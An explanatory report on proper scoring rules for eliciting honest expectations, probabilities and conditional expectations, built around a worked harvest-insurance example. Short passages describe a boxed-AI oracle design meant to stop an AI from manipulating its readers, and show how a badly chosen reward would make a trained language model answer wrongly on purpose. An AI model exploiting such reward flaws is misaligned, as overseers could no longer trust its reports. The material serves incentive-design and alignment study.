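# Proper scoring rules for eliciting conditional expectations and probabilities from a predictor that is never told the outcome

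## What is being asked of the predictor

A proper scoring rule is a formula for rewarding forecasts so that a forecaster earns the largest reward, on average, by reporting honestly. Meteorologists have used such rules to grade statements like "a 70% chance of rain". Economists use them to elicit people's beliefs in experiments, and one writer on AI safety has proposed using them to get honest answers from an AI system. In this report, *predictor* means any forecaster, whether a person, a program or an AI system.

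Suppose an insurer wants to know what share of a district's harvest the predictor expects farmers to lose this year. She cannot observe this expectation directly, and the predictor may not report it truthfully if asked. An agronomist, for example, might inflate the figure for fear of missing a disaster, or lower it to keep a client happy. The insurer can influence the report only through the reward, so she must set a reward formula in advance under which the predictor expects to earn the most by reporting its true estimate.

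The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti saw this as a problem of measurement. Because opinions can't be observed directly, he held that a useful definition of probability has to include a procedure that reveals a person's opinions through their observable decisions. A scoring rule is one such procedure.

### A harvest and a drought

A *random quantity* is a number that the predictor does not know for certain. Let X be the share of the harvest lost, between 0 and 1. An *event* either happens or does not. Let B be the event of a drought. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013), in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, define both terms using *states*, the ways the world might turn out. A random quantity assigns a number to every state, and an event is a set of states. Real beliefs about a harvest would involve many more states, but four are enough for the arithmetic.

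| State | Predictor's probability | Share lost (X) | Drought indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought, heavy loss | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Drought, light loss | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1 |
| No drought, heavy loss | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0 |
| No drought, light loss | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0 |

The *expectation* of X, written E[X], is the average of its values, each weighted by its probability. Here that is 0.084 + 0.016 + 0.0192 + 0.0608, or 0.18. The predictor's best guess in the everyday sense would be 0.08, by far the most likely loss, and the farmers don't lose exactly 0.18 in any of the four states. An insurer setting a premium still needs the expectation, because losses over many such districts would average 0.18 if the predictor's beliefs were right.

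The last column of the table holds the *indicator* of the drought, written I_B, which equals 1 if B happens and 0 if it does not. Its expectation is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, which is the probability of a drought, P(B). The probability of any event is the expectation of its indicator, so any method for eliciting expectations also elicits probabilities. De Finetti used one word, *prevision*, for both, and Schervish and his co-authors write an event and its indicator with the same letter.

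Often the insurer wants something narrower. If she sells cover against drought alone, the overall figure of 0.18 is of little use to her, and she needs to know how much the predictor expects farmers to lose given that a drought comes. This is the *conditional expectation* E[X|B], the average of X over the drought states only. Multiplying X by the indicator wipes out the states without a drought, which leaves E[X·I_B] = 0.084 + 0.016 = 0.1. Dividing by the probability of a drought then gives

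E[X|B] = E[X·I_B] / P(B) = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

The same sum over the other two states gives E[X|not B] = 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1. Weighting the two conditional expectations by the probabilities of drought and no drought recovers the overall expectation, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

She may also care about a particular threshold, say because her contracts pay out only on large losses. Let A be the event that farmers lose more than 0.4 of the harvest. The probability of A is 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6 given a drought, 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05 without one, and 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 overall.

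### Paying for a number

The predictor gives a number q, the *report*. Later a *grader*, which may be a person or a mechanism, observes the outcome and computes the reward using a *scoring rule*, a formula that takes the report and the outcome. The standard example is the quadratic reward, 2qX − q², where X is the outcome. If the predictor reports 0.18 and farmers lose 0.70 of the harvest, it earns 2 × 0.18 × 0.70 − 0.18² = 0.2196. If they lose only 0.08, it earns −0.0036.

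That second case is the most likely, with probability 0.76, and in it a report of 0.08 would give the predictor a reward of 0.0064 instead of −0.0036. But a *reward-maximising* predictor chooses the report with the highest expected reward according to its own beliefs, averaged over all four states, including the rare ones in which a higher report gives a much larger reward. Under the quadratic reward, the expected reward is 0.0224 for a report of 0.08 and 0.018 for a report of 0.30. The honest report of 0.18 has an expected reward of 0.0324, the highest possible, because the expected reward falls by the square of the distance between the report and the true expectation.

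A scoring rule with this property is *strictly proper*, which means that whatever the predictor believes, its true expectation is the only report with the highest expected reward. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a friend who knows about weather and believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. Suppose her payment equals the probability she assigned to the weather that occurs. She can expect 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 if she reports her real beliefs, but 0.70 if she exaggerates and claims to be certain of sunshine.

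The word "strictly" matters because a rule can be proper without giving the predictor any reason to be honest. A rule that pays zero whatever the report and whatever the weather is proper, since no report earns more than the honest one, but every other report earns just as much. Terminology varies. Neyman writes "proper" for the strict property and "weakly proper" for the loose one. Schervish and colleagues write "strictly proper", and mention that some authors keep that phrase for rules that elicit a whole probability distribution and write "strictly consistent" where the target is only an average. They also work with losses to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, which only changes the sign of the formulas.

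A report is honest in this sense if it matches the predictor's beliefs, even if those beliefs are inaccurate. A predictor that has badly misjudged the district's climate will report a badly wrong number under a strictly proper rule, because that number maximizes the score it expects.

### What "never told the outcome" means

In March the insurer announces the quadratic reward and the predictor reports 0.18. In September a loss adjuster inspects the fields, settles the value of X and computes the reward. The predictor made its only choice in March, using the beliefs it had then, and nothing it might hear in September could change that choice. Even if the insurer dismissed the agronomist or switched off the program in April, reporting 0.18 in March would still have had a higher expected reward than reporting 0.30.

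The predictor makes its report first. Its reward depends on a fact about the world, but the predictor need not observe either the fact or the reward. Seeing results can help a forecaster form better beliefs later, but the choice of scoring rule concerns only whether it honestly reports the beliefs it already has.

The argument makes the substantial assumption that the predictor understands the rule and chooses its report for the sake of the reward the rule defines, whether or not it will ever receive that reward. This is hard to assume of a human expert, since money that never arrives is a poor motive. For an AI system, a designer can at least write down a goal that is a function of facts about the world, such as the size of the harvest and the number in the report, so the system doesn't need to receive anything afterwards.

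A different problem arises when nobody learns the outcome, or nobody learns it in time to pay anyone, as with a forecast of how much the Earth will warm over the century. For such cases, Neyman points to methods like Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", which compare each expert's answers with those of other experts.

### From weather forecasts to a boxed AI

The early work came out of weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the grading systems of his day tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than what the weather would be. He proposed adding up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the weather that occurred and 0 for the weather that did not, and averaging the total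 over all occasions. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. Ten real forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who put the chance at 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier expected forecasters to learn by experience that false confidence would worsen their scores, so his forecasters, unlike the predictor in the harvest example, saw their scores. I. J. Good approached the problem from the theory of rational behaviour. *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992), which came from his lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory.

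In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy considered how to pay a weatherman for forecasts, in a paper called "Measures of the Value of Information". In a later letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the first problem was to pay the man so that he "will tell you his actual subjective probabilities", which put a definite requirement on the payment rule. He had also wanted the weatherman to carry out any costly experiments that his client would have thought worth the price. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. The mathematician Gleason found an error that affected the case of only two possible weathers. In 1971 Hendrickson and Buehler, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised McCarthy's description of the proper rules. In the same year Leonard Savage published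 what is now the subject's central result, that every strictly proper rule for probabilities corresponds to a strictly convex function, a curve or surface that bends upwards everywhere. This function gives an honest predictor's expected reward for each belief it might hold.

De Finetti's version is the closest to the harvest example because he dealt with expectations of any bounded quantity, and with conditions, from the start. As Schervish and colleagues recount, his 1974 theory had two parts. In the first, a person names a fair price for X, at which he must be ready to buy or sell, and tries to avoid prices that would guarantee him a loss. In the second, he names a number and receives a penalty equal to the square of its distance from X, but if the question is conditional and the condition fails, there is no penalty. De Finetti proved that anyone who wants to be consistent in both must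 give the same number in both, so a predictor who names 0.18 as the fair price of a ticket worth X must also report 0.18 under the squared penalty.

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, later applied the same mathematics to a "boxed" AI, one whose only contact with the outside is a message it sends, in a series of posts collected in *True answers from AI*. The AI's goal is the quadratic reward, which counts only in the rare cases when a random process erases the message before anyone can read it, so the AI gains nothing by using the message to influence its readers. In the harvest example, where X is the quantity that interests the questioner and B is the condition, his basic design has the AI report E[X], E[X·I_B], P(B) and E[X|B] in a single message. A predictor with the beliefs in the table would send 0.18, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

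## Writing a reward that makes the true expectation the best report

If an insurer pays the predictor qX, the report multiplied by the share of the harvest lost, the predictor gains by exaggerating, as did the friend who claimed to be certain of sunshine. A high report does earn more when the loss is heavy, but the predictor's expected reward is q × 0.18, which is largest when q is 1. Reporting 1, which claims that farmers will lose everything, earns 0.18 on average, while the honest report earns 0.0324. Any predictor that thinks a loss is possible will therefore report 1, and the insurer will learn almost nothing.

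Her next idea might be to penalize the predictor by the distance between its report and the outcome, with a reward of −|q − X|. This does elicit a definite number, but not the expectation. Suppose the predictor lowers its report from 0.18 to 0.17. Its reward rises by 0.01 if the loss turns out to be 0.08 and falls by at most 0.01 otherwise. Since it gives the 0.08 loss a probability of 0.76, lowering the report raises its expected reward, and this remains true until the report reaches 0.08. The expected distance there is 0.1, against 0.152 for the honest report. In general, the best report under this reward is the *median*, the value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. An insurer who took 0.08 for the expectation would set premiums that covered less than half of her average claims.

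People often make the same mistake when grading real forecasts. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) simulated a volatile asset and compared three forecasters over 100,000 forecasts. A "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and always gave the true expectation, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and beat her by a factor of about 18 on absolute percentage error. Of the four measures Gneiting tried, only squared error put the statistician first. Yet in the most recent business survey he gathered, from 2007, 44% of respondents used absolute percentage error, 36% used absolute error and 9% used squared error. Gneiting recommended that anyone requesting a forecast either announce the scoring formula in advance or name the feature they want, such as the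 expectation, and then score the forecast with a formula that fits that feature.

### Deriving the quadratic reward

The reward qX fails because raising the report always adds the same amount per unit, so the predictor never has a reason to stop. The insurer needs a charge that grows with the report. For each small increase from a report of q, it can add 2X per unit to the reward and subtract 2q per unit. If the predictor's true expectation, E[X], is Q, the reward changes on average by 2Q − 2q per unit. This is positive while q is below Q and negative once q is above Q, so the predictor does best by reporting Q. Adding up these changes from 0 to q gives the quadratic reward, 2qX − q².

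A little algebra confirms that the predictor does best at Q. Its expected reward is

2qQ − q² = Q² − (q² − 2qQ + Q²) = Q² − (q − Q)².

The predictor controls only q, so it can't change Q². The subtracted term, (q − Q)², is zero if q = Q and positive otherwise. The expected reward therefore has its only maximum at q = Q, and a misreport lowers it by exactly (q − Q)². In the harvest example, reporting 0.30 instead of 0.18 lowers the expected reward by 0.12² = 0.0144, which is the difference between the earlier figures of 0.0324 and 0.018. Reporting 0.06, which is equally far off in the other direction, lowers it by the same amount.

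For any report, the quadratic reward is a multiple of X plus a constant, so X affects the expected reward only through its average. For every report, a predictor certain of a loss of exactly 0.18 would have the same expected reward as the predictor in the harvest example, although their beliefs are quite different. A reward based on absolute distance doesn't have this property, which allows the median to be the best report instead of the average.

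### Other rules from convex curves

For a report of 0.30, the quadratic reward is 0.6X − 0.09, where X is the outcome. This is the tangent line to the curve X² at the point 0.30. Every other report gives the tangent at a different point, so choosing a report means choosing a tangent to this curve.

Any other strictly convex curve will do in place of the square. Let g be such a curve and g'(q) its slope at q. The reward is then

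S(q, X) = g(q) + (X − q)g'(q).

Setting g(q) = q² gives q² + 2q(X − q), which is the quadratic reward again. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) states the rule in this form as a way to reward an AI system that only answers questions.

Every such rule is strictly proper because a strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact. For a fixed report q, the reward is a straight line in X, so the expected reward is the line's height at the average outcome, Q. This line is the tangent to g at q, and its height at Q is g(q) + (Q − q)g'(q). The expected reward is therefore below g(Q) for every report other than Q, and equals g(Q) when the report is Q. This is why the curve in Savage's result gives an honest predictor's expected reward.

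Reporting q instead of the true expectation Q lowers the expected reward by the vertical gap at Q between the curve and its tangent at q. This gap is g(Q) − g(q) − (Q − q)g'(q), which mathematicians call a *Bregman divergence*. For g(x) = x², it is (q − Q)².

Savage proved a converse, which Gneiting restates with its conditions. Gneiting uses penalties, where lower is better. He assumes that the penalty is never negative, is zero when the forecast equals the outcome, is continuous in the forecast, and has a continuous derivative in the forecast wherever forecast and outcome differ. Under these conditions, the true expectation is a best report for every distribution on a closed, bounded range if and only if the penalty has the form g(X) − g(q) − (X − q)g'(q) for some convex g. The corresponding reward is the tangent formula minus g(X). If g is strictly convex, the true expectation is the only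 best report for every distribution under which X and g(X) both have finite expectations. Requiring the penalty to be nonnegative rules out very little, because a designer can usually meet this condition by subtracting the score of a perfect forecast.

To see where the convex curve comes from, suppose a predictor thinks X will be either a or b, and let x be its true expectation, which lies between them. If x is the best report, a small change in the report must have no effect on the expected reward at x. The average of X − x is also zero, by definition. Both averages use the same two probabilities, so the rate at which the reward changes with the report, divided by X − x, must be the same whether X is a or b. This holds for every such pair, so the ratio can depend only on the report. The rate of change is therefore w(q)(X − q) for some nonnegative weight w(q). Differentiating the tangent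 formula gives the same expression, with w(q) as the rate at which the slope of g increases. Apart from adding terms in X alone, the designer can choose only how heavily to weight each part of the scale.

### Adding a term to the reward, or multiplying it

If the insurer pays S(q, X) + h(X), where h(X) depends only on the outcome, the predictor's expected reward is E[S(q, X)] + E[h(X)]. The report doesn't affect the second term, so the best report is unchanged. The most familiar example is the squared-error reward −(q − X)². It expands to 2qX − q² − X², which is the quadratic reward minus X², and Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the AI has no influence over the subtracted term. In the harvest example, E[X²] is about 0.0761, so switching to squared error lowers the expected reward from 0.0324 to −0.0437 for the honest report and from 0.018 to −0.0581 for a report of 0.30. The difference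 between the two reports is still 0.0144. The two rules are interchangeable only if the predictor can choose only its report. If it could also affect the harvest, the −X² term would give it a reason to make X² smaller.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call two rules equivalent if they differ only by a positive constant factor and a term that depends only on the outcome. An insurer can use this freedom to avoid billing the predictor. If q and X lie between 0 and 1, so does a payment of 1 − (q − X)². Dropping the X² term helps when X has no upper limit, because E[X²] may then be infinite even though E[X] is finite, which gives every report an infinite expected squared error. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, note that without the X² term the rule works for every distribution with a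 finite expectation.

Multiplying the reward by something that depends on the outcome can move the best report away from the true expectation. Suppose the insurer divides the squared error by X² because she prefers to think in percentages. Errors then count for much less in years of heavy loss than in good years. A general result from Gneiting on weighted penalties implies that the best report is E[1/X] / E[1/X²], which is about 0.084 in the harvest example.

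This can happen by accident in the training of AI systems. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a large language model to forecast events by rewarding it with a proper score. The usual version of their training method takes a group of reports on the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards. Subtracting the average doesn't change the direction of training, on average. But the spread can depend on which outcome happened, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others. Suppose two outcomes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the rewards spread twice as widely when the less likely one happens. Dividing by the spread halves that outcome's relative weight, so in large groups, training pulls the model's report for the likelier outcome towards 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. Ye and colleagues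 found that dividing by the spread made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top choice was right, so checking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Choosing a rule

An honest predictor reports the same number under every strictly proper rule, but the rules penalize a given error by different amounts. The main alternative to the quadratic family is the *logarithmic* reward, X ln q + (1 − X) ln(1 − q), which comes from the curve g(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The table compares the expected reward lost through four misreports.

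| | Quadratic | Squared-error | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2qX − q² | −(q − X)² | X ln q + (1 − X) ln(1 − q) |
| Possible rewards | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 down to minus infinity |
| Honest predictor expects, at 0.18 | 0.0324 | −0.0437 | −0.4714 |
| Cost of 0.30 when the truth is 0.18 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0378 |
| Cost of 0.509 when the truth is 0.5 | 0.000081 | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
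| Cost of 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Cost of 0.03 when the truth is 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0092 |

The quadratic and squared-error rewards penalize an error of a given size equally wherever it falls on the scale. Schervish and colleagues give the weight w(q) for squared error as a constant 2. For the logarithmic reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 in the middle and about 101 at 0.01. So the logarithmic reward penalizes an error of 0.009 near the bottom of the scale almost 90 times as heavily as an equal error in the middle.

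The last two rows of the table show why this matters to someone comparing forecasters. If the truth is 0.01, the quadratic reward ranks a forecaster who says 0.001 above one who says 0.03, and the logarithmic reward reverses the order. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that proper rules can disagree like this about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. Of two public forecasting sites they mention, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. According to *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025), researchers have written far more about which rules are proper than about which proper rule to use, and in practice people mostly pick one of a few standard rules. Neyman suggests the logarithmic rule for a questioner who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. An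 insurer worried about a once-in-a-thousand-years flood would care about that difference, but one pricing ordinary harvest losses probably wouldn't.

The logarithmic reward also has no lower limit. A predictor that reports 0 for something that then happens receives minus infinity, which no grader can actually give. Designers usually cap the penalty at its value for some small probability, which weakens the rule near 0 and 1. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which uses a logarithmic reward to train language models to state their confidence, every report between 0 and a small constant gets the same reward, so the model has no incentive to distinguish between them. A careless cap does more damage, because it can make a false report the best one. Suppose the grader treats the probability given to the actual outcome as 0.01 whenever it is lower, and changes nothing else. A predictor that believes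 an event has a 2% chance then expects a reward of −0.098 if it reports 2% and −0.092 if it reports 0. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of the logarithmic score, which has a cap of this general kind, is not exactly proper.

The logarithmic reward's lack of a lower bound causes another problem if the reward depends on anything besides the report. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer a question and state a confidence q that the answer was correct. Let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Their reward is C − (q − C)², a bonus for being correct minus the squared error of the confidence. Because C² = C, this simplifies to 2qC − q², which is the quadratic reward. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being correct therefore has an expected reward of p², so it does best by choosing the answer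 most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence. If a logarithmic term replaces the squared error, an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with confidence 0, earns 0. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, stated with confidence 0.3, has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper rules can replace the squared error if the bonus for a correct answer is large enough. They tested their own version on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 for their model and 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Their model's accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

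The quadratic reward is the safer default for a quantity between 0 and 1 when values near the extremes are of no special interest. It is bounded, a grader can compute it by hand, and the expected reward lost by misreporting depends only on the size of the misreport. Savage showed that, up to a constant factor, squared error is the only rule in its class whose penalty stays the same when the forecast and outcome are swapped.

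### What the proof assumes

The tangent argument compares reports by their average reward, which assumes that the predictor values reward linearly, so that twice the reward is worth twice as much to it. A risk-averse predictor doesn't, and its best report can differ from its true expectation. The argument also assumes that the predictor weights each outcome by the probability it believes that outcome has. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* concerns people who distort those probabilities when they evaluate a gamble. Such a person reports his distorted weights instead of his beliefs, even if the questioner adjusts the rule to fit his attitude to money. She can recover his beliefs only if she knows how he distorts them.

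The predictor must also have no other stake in the number it gives. Suppose a seed company that profits from pessimistic forecasts offers the agronomist an extra 0.1 × q for his report. His expected reward becomes 2qQ − q² + 0.1q, which is highest at q = Q + 0.05, so he reports 0.23 instead of 0.18. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, but it is no longer his whole reward.

Finally, the proof holds Q fixed while q varies, so the report must not change X or its distribution. If farmers read the forecast and irrigate their fields in response, Q depends on q and the proof no longer applies.

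### Honest reports from ignorant predictors

Suppose a second predictor knows nothing about the district and considers every loss from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its expectation is 0.5, so under the quadratic reward it reports 0.5 and expects to earn 0.25. If the beliefs in the harvest table are accurate, it will earn 2 × 0.5 × 0.18 − 0.25 = −0.07 on average, while the better-informed predictor will earn 0.0324. The uninformed predictor expects a much larger reward than the informed one but earns less, so a high expected reward is not evidence of a good forecast.

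Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The *information gap* is the expected loss in score from finding only some of the available evidence, and the *reporting gap* is the expected loss from reporting something other than what the found evidence supports. The reporting gap includes bad reasoning as well as misreporting, because they measure it against the evidence rather than the model's own beliefs. On one set of test questions, their training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). They swapped evidence between versions of the model and found that it had improved both at gathering evidence and at turning evidence into probabilities.

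Any strictly proper rule gives a predictor a reason to look for evidence before it reports. If the predictor in the harvest example could find out in March whether a drought was coming, it would report 0.5 in a drought year and 0.1 otherwise, and its expected quadratic reward would be 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.058. Without that information, its expected reward is 0.0324. It would therefore gain by investigating if the effort reduced its reward by less than 0.0256, which is the kind of incentive McCarthy wanted for his weatherman.

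## Adding a condition to the question

If the predictor in the harvest example knew that a drought was coming, it would report an expected loss of 0.5. The insurer can get the same figure in March, when nobody knows what the summer will bring, by changing when she pays. She announces that she will pay the quadratic reward if there is a drought, and nothing if there isn't, whatever the report. This is a *called-off score*:

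I_B · (2qX − q²).

Multiplying by the indicator cancels the reward in every year without a drought.

### Why the best report is the conditional expectation

The predictor doesn't know in March whether its report will count. But its report makes no difference to what it earns in a year without a drought, so it may as well choose the report that would be best in a drought. For any scoring rule S,

E[I_B · S(q, X)] = P(B) · E[S(q, X)|B] + P(not B) · 0.

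The predictor's report doesn't affect P(B), so as long as P(B) is positive, the best report maximises E[S(q, X)|B]. This is the ordinary scoring problem with the predictor's beliefs about drought years in place of its overall beliefs. In the harvest example, the predictor gives a drought year a 0.6 chance of a heavy loss and a 0.4 chance of a light one. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report is therefore E[X|B]. Schervish and colleagues state this as a proposition and call it trivial.

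With the harvest numbers, the expected reward is 0.2 × (q − q²). It is 0.05 for a report of 0.5, 0.042 for a report of 0.3, and about 0.0295 for a report of 0.18, the overall expectation. A misreport of size d lowers the expected reward by 0.2d², compared with d² under the unconditional quadratic reward. The incentive to be honest therefore weakens as the condition becomes rarer.

The predictor doesn't have to tell the insurer how likely a drought is, or even settle on an exact figure. If it lowered P(B) from 0.2 to 0.05 but still thought that 60% of droughts cause heavy losses, its expected reward would be 0.05 × (q − q²), which is also highest at 0.5.

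Doubts about P(B) do matter if they are tied to doubts about the losses. Suppose the predictor gives equal credence to two climate models. In the first, a drought has a probability of 0.1 and destroys 0.3 of the harvest on average. In the second, the figures are 0.3 and 0.6. The overall probability of a drought is then 0.2, and the predictor's best report is (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.2 = 0.525. This is higher than 0.45, the simple average of 0.3 and 0.6, because a drought would be evidence for the second model, which makes droughts more likely. The insurer doesn't need to know about the models to get the right answer.

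She could also pay a flat fee, rather than nothing, in every year without a drought. This wouldn't change the best report, provided that the predictor can't influence whether there is a drought.

### Where the indicator goes

Where the indicator appears in the formula determines which number the predictor reports. The table shows four rewards with the harvest numbers filled in.

| Reward | Expected reward | Best report | What it elicits |
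|---|---|---|---|
| 2qX − q² | 0.36q − q² | 0.18 | E[X] |
| I_B · (2qX − q²) | 0.2q − 0.2q² | 0.5 | E[X\|B] |
| 2q · I_B · X − q² | 0.2q − q² | 0.1 | E[X·I_B] |
| 2q · I_B − q² | 0.4q − q² | 0.2 | P(B) |

With the indicator outside the brackets, the rule subtracts q² only in a drought. With the indicator next to X, it subtracts q² every year but still adds 2qX only in a drought. The average amount subtracted is then five times as large for the same report, so the predictor maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.1 instead of 0.5.

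It's easy to make this mistake with a spreadsheet. Suppose the insurer keeps a column for drought losses and enters 0 for each year without a drought. If she scores every row, her score is 2q · I_B · X − q², and the predictor should report 0.1. If she leaves the no-drought rows blank and skips them, she is using the called-off score, and the predictor should report 0.5.

If her policies pay out the lost share of the harvest, but only in a drought, then the fair premium per unit of cover is E[X·I_B] = 0.1. Once a drought begins, she must have E[X|B] = 0.5 per unit ready on average. She could ask for E[X·I_B] and divide it by the reported probability of a drought to get E[X|B], since 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

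### One question or two

Dividing gives the right answer if both reports are exact, but small errors in the reports can become large errors in the ratio when the denominator is small. If the predictor reports 0.19 or 0.21 for the probability of a drought instead of 0.2, the ratio is 0.526 or 0.476 instead of 0.5, which is probably close enough for the insurer. If the probability of a drought is only 0.02 and the true conditional expectation is still 0.5, then E[X·I_B] is 0.01, and the same error of 0.01 in the reported probability gives a ratio of 1 or 0.33.

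The scoring rule does little to prevent this. Under the quadratic reward, reporting 0.01 instead of 0.02 for the probability of a drought doubles the insurer's estimate from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the predictor's expected reward by only 0.0001. If she asked for the conditional expectation directly, with a called-off score, reporting 1 instead of 0.5 would lower the expected reward by 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, which is 50 times as much. A predictor that is careless, or trained only approximately to maximise its reward, is therefore more likely to answer the direct question correctly.

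So if the insurer wants only the conditional expectation, she should ask for it directly. Asking for the two parts makes sense when she needs them anyway, as she does for the premium, or when she doesn't yet know which conditions she will care about. Suppose she also asks about floods, and a drought and a flood can't happen in the same year. She can divide the sum of the two values of E[X·I_B] by the sum of the two probabilities to get the expected loss given either disaster. The two conditional expectations alone wouldn't be enough, because she wouldn't know how to weight them.

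She can also ask all three questions and add up the rewards. Each report affects only its own reward, so the predictor still does best by answering each question honestly. If the answers don't satisfy E[X·I_B] = P(B) · E[X|B], she knows before the harvest that at least one is wrong.

### De Finetti's called-off bets

De Finetti defined a conditional expectation as the price of a bet that is called off if the condition fails. For example, a seller might offer a ticket that pays X, but refund the price and keep the payout if there is no drought. A buyer who pays p gains I_B · (X − p). The *conditional prevision* of X given B is the fair price of this bet, whatever the stake. In the harvest example, the predictor expects the buyer to gain 0.1 − 0.2p, which is zero at the fair price of 0.5.

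These prices have to fit together. Suppose a muddled predictor gives 0.1 for E[X·I_B], 0.4 for P(B) and 0.5 for E[X|B], although 0.1 / 0.4 is 0.25. It should then consider all of these bets fair:

- It buys the called-off ticket on X for 0.5, gaining I_B · X − 0.5 · I_B.
- It sells, for 0.1, a ticket that pays X in a drought and nothing otherwise, gaining 0.1 − I_B · X.
- It buys half of a ticket that pays 1 in a drought, at a full price of 0.4, gaining 0.5 · I_B − 0.2.

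The three bets together lose 0.1 whatever happens. De Finetti called a set of prices *coherent* if no finite combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss of at least some fixed amount.

The same muddle shows up in the predictor's scores. Suppose the insurer scores all three answers with squared-error penalties, but cancels the penalty for E[X|B] if there is no drought. The table compares the muddled predictor's total penalty with that of a rival that answers 0.14, 0.38 and 0.46.

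| Outcome | Penalty for 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | Penalty for 0.14, 0.38, 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Drought, heavy loss | 0.7600 | 0.7556 |
| Drought, light loss | 0.4600 | 0.4556 |
| No drought | 0.1700 | 0.1640 |

The rival set of answers does better in every case, so we can tell before the harvest that the first set was a poor choice.

Schervish and colleagues prove that a set of conditional forecasts avoids a sure loss in betting if and only if no rival set beats it by some fixed margin in every case under called-off scores. They extend de Finetti's work with squared error to a large family of strictly proper rules.

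The proof turns a change of forecast into a bet. For squared error, moving from p to a rival forecast r reduces the penalty by

(X − p)² − (X − r)² = 2(r − p) · (X − (p + r)/2).

This is the gain from betting on X at a price halfway between the two forecasts. The change amounts to buying at a price above p if r is above p, or selling at a price below p if r is below p. Either way, the terms are slightly worse than at p. So if a rival set beat the original forecasts in every case, the same bets at the original prices would make a guaranteed profit. Whoever took the other side would be certain to lose, so the original forecasts can't have been coherent.

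The converse argument starts with bets that guarantee a loss and moves each forecast slightly in the opposite direction. The muddled predictor loses by buying the called-off ticket at 0.5, so the rival's forecast is lower, at 0.46. For small enough moves, the halfway prices are so close to the original ones that the guaranteed loss becomes a guaranteed improvement in the score.

Biazzo, Gilio and Sanfilippo, in *Coherent conditional previsions and proper scoring rules*, prove a similar equivalence for quantities with finitely many possible values and for any continuous, bounded, strictly proper rule. Their test is stricter because a set of forecasts fails if some other set does at least as well in every case, with no fixed margin required.

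Coherence is a much weaker requirement than accuracy or honesty. A predictor could coherently report 0.02 for P(B), 0.6 for E[X|B] and 0.012 for E[X·I_B] while believing something else. The theorem shows that inconsistent answers are always a mistake under these scores. The insurer's reason to expect honest answers is still that honesty maximises the expected reward.

### Ratios of expectations

A conditional expectation is a ratio of two ordinary expectations, E[X·I_B] and E[I_B], and the called-off score is a special case of a rule for eliciting ratios. Let r and s be any two quantities that the grader can observe, where s is never negative and has a positive expectation. Consider the reward

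2q · r − q² · s.

Its expected value is 2q · E[r] − q² · E[s], which is highest at q = E[r] / E[s]. Setting r = X·I_B and s = I_B gives the called-off score. Setting s = 1 gives the other three rewards in the table of placements, with r equal to X, X·I_B or I_B.

Some useful ratios don't involve a condition. If the insurer charges by the acre and doesn't yet know how many acres farmers will plant, she may want the expected total loss divided by the expected acreage. She can elicit this ratio by setting r to the total loss and s to the number of acres.

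Gneiting proves the general result, in which any strictly convex curve g can replace the square. Written as a reward, and without terms that depend only on the outcome, his formula is

g(q) · s + g'(q) · (r − q · s).

He also proves a converse for the case where r is X multiplied by s and s is a continuous function of X. Under the same smoothness conditions as in Savage's theorem, no other formulas work, apart from changes that don't affect the best report.

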